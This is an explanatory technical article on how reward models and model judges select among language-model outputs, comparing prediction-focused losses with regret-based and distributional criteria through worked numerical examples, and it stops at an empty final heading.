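# Expected reward, distributional criteria and decision-focused losses when a reward model chooses among language-model outputs

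## How a reward model chooses among outputs

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and one output of a language model and returns a number, called the score. Developers fit it to human judgements, then use its scores where asking people every time would be too slow or too expensive. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, sort the uses into selecting data for fine-tuning, training the language model, and ranking several candidate outputs when the model answers. Most reward models are themselves language models with a small extra layer that produces the number. A developer can do the same job without that layer by prompting an ordinary language model, called a model judge, to compare or rate outputs in words.

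Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gave an early example for language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They showed people four continuations of a text, asked which was best, fitted a reward model to the answers and trained GPT-2 to score well on it. On a style task, people preferred the text of a model trained with 5,000 such answers to the original model's 86% of the time.

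When a proof checker or unit tests can check an answer, a developer can keep one that passes. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that the vast majority of real uses allow no such check, and that choosing by a learned score has become standard practice for those uses. Advice, dialogue and creative writing are typical examples.

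In a hypothetical example, a language model produces three candidate outputs for the prompt "How should I treat a small burn at home?" Ten people rate the helpfulness of each output from 0 to 4. For simplicity, we assume these ten people are the only users.

| Output | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A: short standard advice | one 2, eight 3s, one 4 | 3.0 |
| B: detailed advice that assumes a first-aid kit | two 0s, eight 4s | 3.2 |
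| C: "see a doctor" | ten 2s | 2.0 |

The true reward is the quality the score should track. Here it is the mean rating, so B is the best output by a small margin, although two of the ten people found it useless. In practice nobody has the full table, and experimenters often use the score of a stronger "gold" model in place of the true reward.

### Fitting the scores

Write s(x, y) for the score of output y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for its true reward. The most common way to fit s starts from pairs of outputs and a record of which one a person preferred. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive strength and makes the chance that one item beats another its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an output is e raised to its score, the share becomes a logistic function of the score difference:

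P(y preferred to y′) = σ( s(x, y) − s(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the preference actually observed. For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻ it is

loss = −log σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ),

averaged over all pairs in the data. If the preferred output leads by one point, the model gave that preference a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. With equal scores the loss is 0.69, and if the preferred output trails by one point it is 1.31.

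The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for the burn prompt would not change it, nor would adding a different constant for each prompt. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which presents a dataset of human ratings, warns that a Bradley-Terry score of 4 on one prompt therefore need not mean a better answer than a score of 2 on another. This doesn't matter when choosing among answers to one prompt.

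The other common method starts from ratings of single outputs and minimises the squared error, (s(x, y) − rating)². The resulting scores are on the rating scale and can be compared across prompts. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reports what it describes as the first head-to-head test of the two methods on matched data, in which people both rated and compared the same responses. On RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, the best squared-error model reached 93.0% accuracy. The plain Bradley-Terry model reached 91.5%, and a variant that gives strong preferences more weight reached 92.7%. Initialising the weighted variant from the squared-error model raised its accuracy to 93.7%. These gaps are small, and accuracy on pairs is only loosely related to the quality of the outputs finally chosen.

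The two losses can also rank outputs differently for a more basic reason, which more data would not remove. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is. With unlimited data, squared error recovers the mean reward over the hidden context, while the Bradley-Terry loss ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability of winning a comparison against the alternatives. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot that may or may not mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. To use made-up numbers, suppose the mention lowers the reward by one point for each of the 80% of students who are better off and raises it by ten points for each of the other 20%. The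 mean effect is +1.2, so squared error favours the mention, but the mention loses four comparisons in five, so Bradley-Terry scores favour leaving it out. The paper also proves that the two orderings agree when the random spread around the mean is independent and identically distributed across outputs (with a mild condition on its shape). Real ratings could easily break that condition, as output B's two zeros show.

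### From scores to a choice

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use the scores. The system draws n outputs from the language model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, count best-of-n among the most widely used methods for improving answers at the time of use. Reinforcement learning uses the same scores during training, adjusting the language model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Its usual objective is the mean score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

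Both procedures yield a policy: a rule that gives each prompt a distribution over outputs. A language model is a policy, and so is the same language model with a best-of-16 step on top. The policy value is the expected true reward of what the policy returns. For a policy π and a prompt x,

J(π; x) = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π(· | x),

and averaging over prompts gives the value overall. Regret is the shortfall from the best available choice. If the system returns ŷ from a set of candidates, then

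regret = max r(x, y) − r(x, ŷ), with the maximum over the candidates.

Returning A in the burn example gives a regret of 0.2, and returning C gives 1.2. For a whole policy π, Huang and colleagues use the regret J(π₀; x) − J(π; x), where π₀ is a good policy chosen for comparison. Each of these formulas uses the true reward r to evaluate the result, while the score s only determines which output is returned. As n grows, s and r can diverge, a problem called overoptimisation.

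Sriraman and Block prefer win rate to expected true reward, arguing that if people only ever compare outputs, the numerical size of the reward is partly an artefact of the model. Win rate is the chance that an output of the policy has a higher true reward than an output of a reference policy, with ties counting half. By that measure B beats A outright, and the result would be the same if the margin were 2 points instead of 0.2. Win rate therefore ignores the size of reward differences, which the mean and the next few paragraphs depend on. Their objection is stronger when the data contain only preferences than when people gave ratings.

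### The loss and the criterion

Choosing among outputs with a reward model requires deciding which loss to use to fit the scores and, separately, which feature of an output's reward should determine the ranking.

Suppose one imperfect reward model for the burn prompt gives A, B and C exactly half their true rewards (1.5, 1.6 and 1.0). Its mean squared error is 1.94, which is large on a scale of 0 to 4, but it returns B and has no regret. A second model gives 3.1, 3.0 and 2.0. Its mean squared error is under 0.02, but it returns A. Sriraman and Block point out that, in general, multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes the squared error but not the choice. A prediction-focused loss, such as squared error or the Bradley-Terry loss, measures how well scores predict ratings or preferences, while a decision-focused loss measures the quality of the choices the scores lead to. A decision-focused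 loss would therefore rank the first model above the second.

The criterion is a different matter. The expected-value criterion ranks outputs by mean reward. A distributional criterion ranks them by some other feature of the reward distribution: a quantile, the average of the worst cases, or the mean minus a penalty for spread. Let Z be the reward of one output, which varies from person to person. *Return Capping* (2025) has the standard definitions for a quantity one wants to be large. The α-quantile, also known as the value at risk, is

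Q(α) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α,

and the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the quantiles below that level:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q(u) du.

In words, CVaR at 30% is the mean reward in the worst 30% of cases. For B those cases are the two people who gave 0 and one who gave 4, so the CVaR is 4/3, or 1.33. (For continuous rewards a shortcut works: take the mean of everything at or below the quantile. With lumpy ratings it can fail badly. B's 30% quantile is 4, all ten ratings lie at or below 4, and the shortcut returns the ordinary mean of 3.2.)

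| Criterion | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | B |
| 30% quantile | 3 | 4 | 2 | B |
| 20% quantile | 3 | 0 | 2 | A |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.0 | A |

The jump in B's quantile from 4 to 0 shows a known weakness of quantiles, which mark where the bad tail begins but ignore how bad it gets beyond that point. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) attributes this criticism to Rockafellar and Uryasev, whose 2000 work is its source for CVaR. That literature often uses costs instead of rewards, so its bad tail is the upper one. CVaR takes the whole tail into account, so at 30% it already reflects the two zeros.

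The distributions in this table are exact, so the winner changes because of the criterion, not because of a mistake by a reward model. A decision-focused loss built on policy value cannot produce that change by itself. Policy value is a mean, so such a loss rewards a model for returning B, the output with the highest mean. The criterion and the loss can therefore be chosen independently.

| | Rank by mean reward | Rank by a quantile or CVaR |
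|---|---|---|
| Prediction-focused loss | Fit scores to ratings or preferences; return the highest score | Fit a distribution of rewards for each output; return the output with the best lower quantile or CVaR |
| Decision-focused loss | Fit scores so that the outputs they select have a high mean true reward | Fit scores so that the outputs they select have a high true CVaR |

Ordinary best-of-n is at the top left. At the top right, *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes reward models that output a distribution of rewards, intended partly for risk-aware training. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the clearest example of moving from left to right. They fit one distributional model to preferences and use it to rank replies twice, first in the ordinary way and then by the 1% quantile. The second ranking less often places a harmful reply above a safe one.

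### Three sources of spread

A distributional criterion needs a distribution, and the literature on reward models offers several that are easy to mix up.

Rater disagreement is the spread in a single output's reward that arises because people or their circumstances differ. B's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6, and collecting more ratings from the same population would not reduce it. Disagreement this large is common. In the 2019 study, the researchers themselves compared four outputs at a time and agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. In the raw preferences that Wang and colleagues collected, the agreement statistic (a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.489. They raised it to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar judgements per task and then dropping tasks where the judgements still diverged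 or averaged out to a tie. This filtering makes sense if the aim is one reliable score per output, but it removes some of the evidence needed to rank outputs by a lower quantile. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) instead models the reward of each response as a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, partly to find the responses on which people disagree.

Estimation uncertainty is doubt about the true reward that comes from training the reward model on limited data. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring this uncertainty, describes the predominant method as training several reward models, or several small scoring layers on top of one language model, and using the mean of their scores as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. If three such models score B at 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, the uncertainty is 0.1. More data should reduce this uncertainty, even though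 the raters still disagree as much as before.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, measure disagreement through the variance that each model predicts and estimation uncertainty through the gaps between models in an ensemble. They treat a high value of either as a sign that the score is unreliable, and suggest filtering out such cases. This makes sense for estimation uncertainty but is doubtful for disagreement, since a reward model could predict B's split ratings exactly and still have its score filtered out.

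Finally, reward varies across the outputs that a policy produces for one prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of the score over outputs drawn at random from the policy. If the language model produces A, B and C equally often and their scores equal their true rewards, the standard deviation is 0.52. Best-of-n depends on this spread, because drawing more outputs would gain nothing if they all had the same score.

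The phrase "the CVaR of the reward" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what varies. At the 30% level, B's CVaR is 1.33 across raters and 3.1 across the three reward models in the ensemble. At the same level, the policy's CVaR is 2.0 across its three outputs, with each output assigned its mean reward.

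## The case for accurate rewards and the highest mean

The most common way to choose among outputs has two separate steps. A developer first estimates the mean reward of each output as accurately as possible, and the system then returns the output with the highest estimate. Two results support this approach. Maximising a policy's value requires no information about the rewards beyond their means, and small errors in the estimates guarantee a small loss of value.

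### Why mean rewards are enough

If the true reward r(x, y) is the mean over people, the policy value written out in full is

J(π; x) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y), summed over all outputs y.

A policy's value is the average of the outputs' mean rewards, weighted by the policy's probabilities. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no policy has a higher value than one that always returns the output with the highest mean. In the burn example, a policy that returns A and B equally often has a value of 3.1, while one that always returns B has a value of 3.2. The two zeros affect these values only by lowering B's mean from 4 to 3.2, so no policy's value would change if all ten people had given B exactly 3.2.

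The result also covers reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty depends only on the policy's probabilities, so the objective still depends on the rewards only through their means.

The proof assumes that the policy chooses without knowing who will read the output. If the system knows that a user has no first-aid kit, that fact belongs in the prompt, and B's mean for such users may be far lower. The proof also assumes that policy value is the goal, which someone who wants to protect the two people for whom B fails would reject while still accepting the proof as valid.

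Squared error suits the goal well. For any score s,

expected squared error = variance of the ratings + (r − s)².

Scoring B at 3.2, its mean rating, gives an expected error of 2.56, all of it from disagreement among the raters. Scoring B at 4, its most common rating, gives 3.20. Disagreement adds the same amount whatever the score, so the expected error is always lowest at the mean.

### From estimation error to regret

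Take a fixed set of candidates and suppose that no score is off by more than ε. Let y* be the best candidate and ŷ the one with the highest score. For a single prompt,

r(y*) − r(ŷ) = [r(y*) − s(y*)] + [s(y*) − s(ŷ)] + [s(ŷ) − r(ŷ)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative because ŷ has the highest score. The other two are at most ε each, so regret is at most 2ε. A reward model that scores both A and B at 3.1 can reach this limit. Each error is 0.1, and the regret is 0.2 if the system breaks the tie in favour of A.

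In practice nobody can check the largest error over all possible outputs, and training minimises an average error instead. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, connect the average to regret. An offline contextual bandit is a problem in which a system learns from a log of past choices. Each entry holds a context, the action taken, and the reward of that action alone. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the action is the output. Suppose the policy that produced the log takes every action with probability at least τ in every context. Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward then gives

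regret ≤ (2/√τ) · √MSE,

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the estimated and true mean rewards, over actions drawn from the policy that produced the log.

The proof starts from the same three brackets. Averaged over contexts, they bound regret by the sum of two mean absolute errors, one on the best policy's outputs and one on the chosen outputs. Each is at most the root of the mean squared error, so the bound contains 2 and √MSE. The log may rarely contain the outputs that these two policies return, but it contains each output with probability at least τ. An output's probability under either policy is therefore at most 1/τ times its probability in the log, and the MSE under either policy is at most 1/τ times the MSE on the log.

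This MSE leaves out disagreement among raters. Even a perfect score for B has a squared error of 2.56 against individual ratings, so a developer who puts an ordinary test loss into the formula will get a bound that is too loose.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the MSE is 0.01, which means a typical error of 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.63. At τ = 0.000001, it is 200, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only if the MSE is below τ/4.

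Language outputs fall in the second case. Probabilities add up to 1, so τ can't exceed one divided by the number of possible outputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that a language model writes in) allows 2.5 billion outputs of two tokens. A 100-token reply in which each token has a 50% chance has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the sampling rule excludes unlikely tokens, some outputs have zero probability, so τ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

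Best-of-n avoids much of this difficulty because it only returns outputs that the language model has drawn. Suppose a developer measures the MSE on independent draws from that same model. The squared error of the selected output is at most the sum of the squared errors of all n draws, which has an expected value of n · MSE. By the earlier steps, the expected regret relative to the best of the n draws is then at most 2√(n · MSE). This bound doesn't depend on how many outputs are possible, but it weakens as the system selects from more draws. With an MSE of 0.01, it is 0.4 for n = 4 and 0.8 for n = 16. At n = 25 it reaches 1 and no longer limits the regret. The bound also doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which moves the policy away from the model whose outputs the developer tested.

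All of these bounds imply that small errors lead to small regret, but regret can be small even with large errors. For example, the reward model that gave every output half its true reward was off by up to 1.6 points and still returned B.

### Learning rewards or learning a policy directly

A developer could also skip the scores and train a policy on the log. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare this approach, policy-based learning, with value-based learning, which fits rewards by squared error and then takes the highest. The basic policy-based method maximises

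(1/N) Σ rᵢ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ,

where aᵢ is the logged action, rᵢ its reward, and pᵢ the probability with which the old policy took it. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the fact that the old policy took some actions more often than others, so the sum is an unbiased estimate of the value of any fixed policy. With small model classes, both methods come with guarantees that regret shrinks as the log grows. The guarantee for value-based learning also requires that the class contain the true reward function.

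The policy-based guarantee fails for large neural networks because they can fit every entry in the log exactly. Suppose the burn prompt appears once, with output C and a rating of 2. The objective rises with the probability of C, so the network learns to return C every time. It would have learned to return A if the log had contained A. When all rewards are positive, maximising the objective therefore means copying the old policy's choices. A value-based model learns only that C earns 2 and has to estimate the rewards of A and B from similar prompts. The paper calls an objective action-stable if one prediction is optimal whichever action the log contains. Squared error has this property because the full list of rewards is always an optimal prediction.

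Subtracting a constant from the rewards makes the policy-based objective stable only if the best action is the only one whose reward stays positive. For the burn prompt, the constant would have to lie between 3.0 and 3.2. Finding such a constant for every prompt is generally as hard as learning the rewards.

More data may not help either. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a problem with two actions, one of which is always better. The old policy took each action half the time. A new policy that copies the logged action from the most similar context picks the worse action half the time, even with unlimited data. If the log included the rewards of both actions, the same kind of policy would learn the better one.

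Their experiments agree with the theory. One turned CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories, into a bandit problem where the action is to choose a category, with a reward of 1 for the right category and 0 for any other. Shifting the rewards to 1.1 and 0.1 makes the policy-based objective unstable, and shifting them to 0.9 and −0.1 makes it stable. The unstable version had the largest error from having data on only one action per image. Value-based learning did best overall, and the stable version matched it on one of the two logs. The CIFAR-10 results come from a single random seed. On a synthetic problem with 50 datasets, having data on only one action per context added almost no error to value-based learning but a good deal to policy-based learning.

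Doubly robust learning is a hybrid method that corrects estimated rewards with the logged ones. If a network fits the log exactly, there is nothing to correct, so the method becomes value-based learning unless the developer uses separate data for estimating the rewards and correcting them.

This is a good argument for fitting rewards, but its scope is limited. According to the paper, policy-based learning may do better when the model class is small and misspecified, or when some actions could never appear in the log, as is normal for language outputs. The claim that neural networks must suffer the same failure as the copying policy is a conjecture. The failure also depends on seeing only one action per context, so it is no reason to avoid a decision-focused loss when people have rated every candidate, as they have in the burn table.

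### Evidence from model judges

A model judge that rates outputs from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each rating. People commonly keep only the most probable rating, the mode, but they could instead weight each rating by its probability and take the mean. Suppose a judge puts 90% on 7 and 10% on 8 for one output, and 60% on 7 and 40% on 4 for another. The mode is 7 for both outputs, but the means are 7.1 and 5.8.

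*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether using the mean of a judge's distribution works better than using its mode. The judges were GPT-4o and three smaller models, which rated one response at a time, rated two together, or said which of two was better. The test sets were RewardBench and 1,132 comparisons on which all the human judges agreed, taken from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions. Picking the correct winner earned one point, and a tie earned half a point. The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases, but these cases share judges and data, so they are far from independent.

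The researchers also tried summaries that penalise spread for two of the judges. One is the mean minus the downside spread, which is the root of the average squared shortfall below the mean. Another compares the 1st percentiles of the two distributions. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of judges that rated single responses from 1 to 9 without first explaining their reasoning.

| Summary of the judge's ratings | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
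|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| Mean | 88.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| Mean minus downside spread | 88.4 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| 1st percentile | 84.3 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 79.2 |

Most of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's modal ratings tied in 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the right response in 72% of those. Compared with breaking ties at random, this accounts for about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, of the 4.0-point gain. Where the modes differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. Breaking ties is still useful for best-of-n, which would otherwise have to choose at random among several outputs rated 7.

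Risk aversion made little difference. Subtracting the downside spread never gained more than 0.6 points over the mean, and sometimes lost a little. The 1st percentile did worse on the 9-point scale, again largely because of ties. On a 99-point scale it came close to the mean and occasionally passed it. But these tests can't show whether a cautious criterion is worth using, because they measure how well each summary predicts the response people preferred, whereas a lower quantile is meant to avoid bad cases even if average quality falls. The judge's spread is also a poor measure of rater disagreement. On MT-Bench, its correlation with the spread of human judgements was only 0.14 to 0.24 when these two judges rated single responses.

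Asking for an explanation before the rating, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, often lowered accuracy. It also narrowed the judge's distribution. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a 0-to-1 scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean from 72.7% to 79.3%, but that of the mode only from 69.6% to 72.2%. Explaining first seems to tie the rating to one line of reasoning, which removes uncertainty that the mean could have reflected. Small judges that compared two responses directly were an exception. Without an explanation, the accuracy of one of them, Prometheus-2-7B, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one reasoning prompt per setting, so the finding may not extend to judges trained to reason at length.

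*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some newer judges, supports the preference for the mean. It compared five rating scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100, across 30 combinations of dataset and judge. Each scale was best in at least one combination, but the mean usually followed human ratings more closely than the mode did. The study then combined six small judges by merging their full distributions, with weights that depend on the example, and taking the mean of the result. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383, against 0.304 with equal weights. The best single judge in each test averaged 0.341, and the combined judges' lead over it was inconclusive. With six more tests added, the average lead was 0.039 (two-sided p = 0.018), although several tests share data. The method uses the spread of each judge's ratings to help estimate the mean, which still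 determines the final ranking.

Adding judges reduces error only up to a limit, because their errors are correlated. Liu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of the six judges. If all the judges are equally accurate, averaging the scores of m judges leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/m of the error variance, where ρ is that correlation. Six judges would remove about 19% of the variance, and no number of similar judges could remove more than 22%.

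*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's ratings of two responses conflict with its direct comparison of them. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, whole-number ratings on a 5-point scale conflicted in 23.3% of pairs. Means on a 100-point scale lowered this to 14.9%, but an older probability-weighted score had already lowered it to 15.8%. Some of the gain is nearly automatic, because equal ratings count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and means are seldom equal.

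In the same study, the researchers also used each kind of rating to select preference pairs, trained language models on the pairs, and had GPT-4o compare the models' outputs with reference answers. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.1% to 20.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.8% to 18.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. These gains are modest, and the researchers changed the scale and the summary together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the mean from that of the finer scale.

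### Uses beyond a single choice

Accurate rewards also remain useful when the policy changes. The argument behind the regret bound holds for any policy, so one set of estimates can predict the value of a policy that didn't exist when the developer fitted them, with an error of at most √(MSE/τ). This bound has the same weakness for language outputs. Stored estimates also save computation. Liu and colleagues store each judge's distributions and use them to test single judges, smaller groups and different weights without running the judges again.

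Scores on the right scale also let a developer weigh reward against other factors, such as speed. Suppose B takes longer to produce, and the developer subtracts 0.15 points for the delay. B still scores higher, 3.05 to 3.0. Under the reward model that gives every output half its true reward, A would now score higher, 1.5 to 1.45, although that model ranked the two correctly before the subtraction.

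Thresholds depend on the scale in the same way. A developer might pass a prompt to a human expert whenever no output has an expected rating of at least 2.5. With accurate scores, B would meet the threshold, but the half-scale model's highest score is 1.6, so the prompt would go to the expert unnecessarily. Bradley-Terry scores, which have no fixed zero point, can't support such a rule without further calibration. Predicting a mean doesn't guarantee good calibration, however. In the main tests by Liu and colleagues, the average gap between predicted and human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06 for their trained combination and at least 0.18 for the single judges and fixed combinations they compared it with.

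An estimated mean is also a prediction that others can audit. If B's score is 3.2, people should rate B at 3.2 on average, and an auditor can check this by collecting new ratings, without knowing which system will use the score. Checking a single output takes many ratings when raters disagree. With a standard deviation of 1.6, an auditor would need about 256 ratings of B to bring the standard error down to 0.1. Averaging the errors over many outputs takes fewer ratings per output and can show, for instance, that a reward model consistently scores medical answers too high.

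## The case for fitting the reward model to the choice it makes

Best-of-n can still pick the best output when the reward model's errors are large, as it did with the model that halved every score. But a tiny error that reverses the top two outputs loses the whole difference between their true rewards. Squared error doesn't distinguish errors that change the choice from errors that don't, so supporters of decision-focused losses conclude that training should evaluate the choice itself.

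The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a buyer can take only one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. Predicting 1.5 and 3 gives a squared error of 1 and the right choice. Predicting 2.5 and 2 gives the same squared error, but the buyer takes the wrong item and loses 0.5. Predicting 0.5 and 3 raises the squared error to 4 and still gives the right choice. Underrating the worse options or overrating the best one doesn't change the choice, so a model that can't avoid errors should make them there. Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that perfect predictions always lead to perfect choices, so the argument only concerns the errors that remain after training.

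### Regret as a training loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, studied problems such as routing, where a model predicts the travel time on each road and a solver picks the route with the lowest predicted total. They proposed the SPO loss (short for "smart predict, then optimize"), which is the true cost of the chosen route minus the true cost of the best one. For best-of-n, outputs replace routes and rewards replace costs. Let sᵢ and rᵢ be the score and true reward of candidate i, and let ★ mark the truly best candidate. If the system returns candidate k, then

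SPO loss = r★ − rₖ,

which is simply the regret. When several candidates tie for the highest score, the definition assumes that the system returns the worst of them. Without this rule, a model could score every output 0 and have a loss of zero, because the best output would be among those tied.

The SPO loss keeps the expected-value criterion, because its average over raters is a constant minus the mean reward of the returned output.

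### Four outputs and one feature

Suppose a language model gives four answers to one prompt, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 sentences after the opening sentence. The reward model's only input is this count, called length, and its score must be a linear function of it, s = a + b × length.

| Length | True reward | Score at slope 0.1 | Score at slope −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
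| 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Least squares gives a slope of 0.1, with a total squared error of 8.70, so the system returns the longest answer, which has a reward of 2. A slope of −0.1 has a slightly higher error (8.90), but the system then returns the shortest answer, which has a reward of 3. No sloping line ranks the answer with reward 4 first, because a sloping line is always highest at one end. The lowest possible regret is therefore 1, and least squares has a regret of 2.

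The example also shows why regret is hard to train on. Every positive slope has a regret of 2 and every negative slope has a regret of 1. (At slope 0 everything ties, and the tie rule gives a regret of 4.) The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent starting at slope 0.1 would never move. The same happens with any scorer, because small changes in its weights change the scores smoothly but the winner changes only when two scores cross. A developer could try both signs here, but couldn't search that way over millions of weights. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that minimising regret includes, as a special case, minimising the number of errors in yes-or-no classification, which is NP-hard in many cases.

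### SPO+, a convex substitute

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with an upper bound that has useful gradients. For best-of-n, the derivation takes three steps. Begin by letting every candidate compete, with a charge for trailing the top score sₖ:

r★ − rₖ ≤ maxᵢ [ α(sᵢ − sₖ) + (r★ − rᵢ) ], for any α ≥ 0.

This holds because candidate k pays no charge and contributes exactly the regret. With a large enough α, the charge rules out every candidate that isn't tied for the top, and the bound becomes exact. Next, fix α at 2, which puts the ideal scores on the same scale as the true rewards. Finally, replace sₖ with s★. Since s★ can't exceed the top score, the right-hand side can only rise, and the result is the SPO+ loss:

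SPO+ = maxᵢ [ 2(sᵢ − s★) + (r★ − rᵢ) ].

The loss is an upper bound on regret. Setting i = k gives 2(sₖ − s★) + (r★ − rₖ), and the first term is never negative because k has the highest score. The maximum is therefore at least the regret, r★ − rₖ.

Each term inside the maximum is linear in the scores, so SPO+ is convex in them. If the scores are linear in the features, minimising the average SPO+ loss is a linear programme. The loss is zero only when the best candidate's score exceeds each other candidate's score by at least half the true difference in their rewards. With two candidates, the loss is max(0, r★ − r − 2(s★ − s)), a version of the hinge loss used in support vector machines. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, it depends on the score difference, but it stops falling once that difference is large enough.

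For the four answers, in order of length, the terms are 1 − 4b, 4 − 2b, 0 and 2 + 2b. The largest term is 4.2 at slope −0.1 and 3.8 at slope 0.1, and it falls to its minimum of 3 at slope 0.5. SPO+ therefore leads to choosing the longest answer, with a reward of 2, as least squares does.

The term responsible is 4 − 2b, which belongs to the answer of length 1. That answer has a reward of 0, and a steeper upward slope puts the best answer further above it. But no sloping line would ever return the answer of length 1, so the bound improves by adding margin against a mistake that cannot happen. Most of the slack comes from fixing α at 2. At slope −0.1 the regret is 1, but the bound with this α is 3.8, and the last step adds 0.4. The bound would be exact at that slope only if α were at least 30.

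SPO+ does much better if the score can also depend on the square of the length. Least squares then scores the four answers 2.35, 1.95, 2.05 and 2.65 and still picks the longest. The SPO+ loss falls to zero for the curve 6.5 × length − 1.5 × length². This curve scores the answers 0, 5, 7 and 6, so the model picks the answer with reward 4. The squared error of these scores is 38.75 even after the best constant shift, compared with 8.45 for least squares.

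Both model classes are misspecified, but the curved one contains a scorer that ranks the best answer first. Suppose a class contains one scorer that does this for every training prompt, and that scaling its scores by a positive constant keeps it in the class. Scaling them up enough then satisfies every margin, so the minimum of SPO+ is zero and so is the regret on those prompts. When the class contains no such scorer, minimising SPO+ only lowers an upper bound on the regret, and the resulting scorer can rank a worse answer first.

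### The softmax policy value

A different substitute makes the choice random. The system returns candidate i with the softmax probability

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the system prefers high scores. Its policy value is V = Σ pᵢrᵢ. Raising sᵢ increases pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/τ and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ/τ. Adding up the effects on V gives

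∂V/∂sᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − V)/τ.

Gradient ascent thus raises the scores of outputs better than the current average and lowers the rest. The changes are larger for outputs the system already returns often.

At slope 0, each of the four answers has probability 1/4, and V is 2.25. The derivative of V with respect to the slope is the covariance of length and reward under these probabilities, divided by τ. At temperature 1 the derivative is 0.125, so gradient ascent increases the slope. Ascent from equal scores always starts in the direction of the least-squares slope, because this covariance also determines that slope's sign. In this example, ascent stops near slope 0.83, where V is about 2.34. A system that samples from the softmax would get this average reward, but best-of-n with the same scores returns the longest answer, which has a reward of 2.

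V approaches 3 as the slope becomes very negative, so the objective itself isn't at fault. Gradient ascent from 0 doesn't get there because V first dips to 2.23 near slope −0.31. Lowering the temperature doesn't help from that starting point, because V depends only on the slope divided by τ. At τ = 0.1, ascent from 0 ends near a slope of 0.083. Temperature does matter from some other starting points. For example, ascent from −0.1 moves toward the better, negative slopes at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 1.

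| Training objective | Slope | Reward of the answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.1 | 2 |
| Regret (SPO loss) | any negative value | 3 |
| SPO+ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Softmax value at τ = 1, from slope 0 | 0.83 | 2 |

Minimising regret directly changes the winner in this example, but minimising either of the two usual substitutes does not. A developer who trains on a decision-focused loss should therefore check the final model's regret on held-out prompts.

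### When the loss can change the winner

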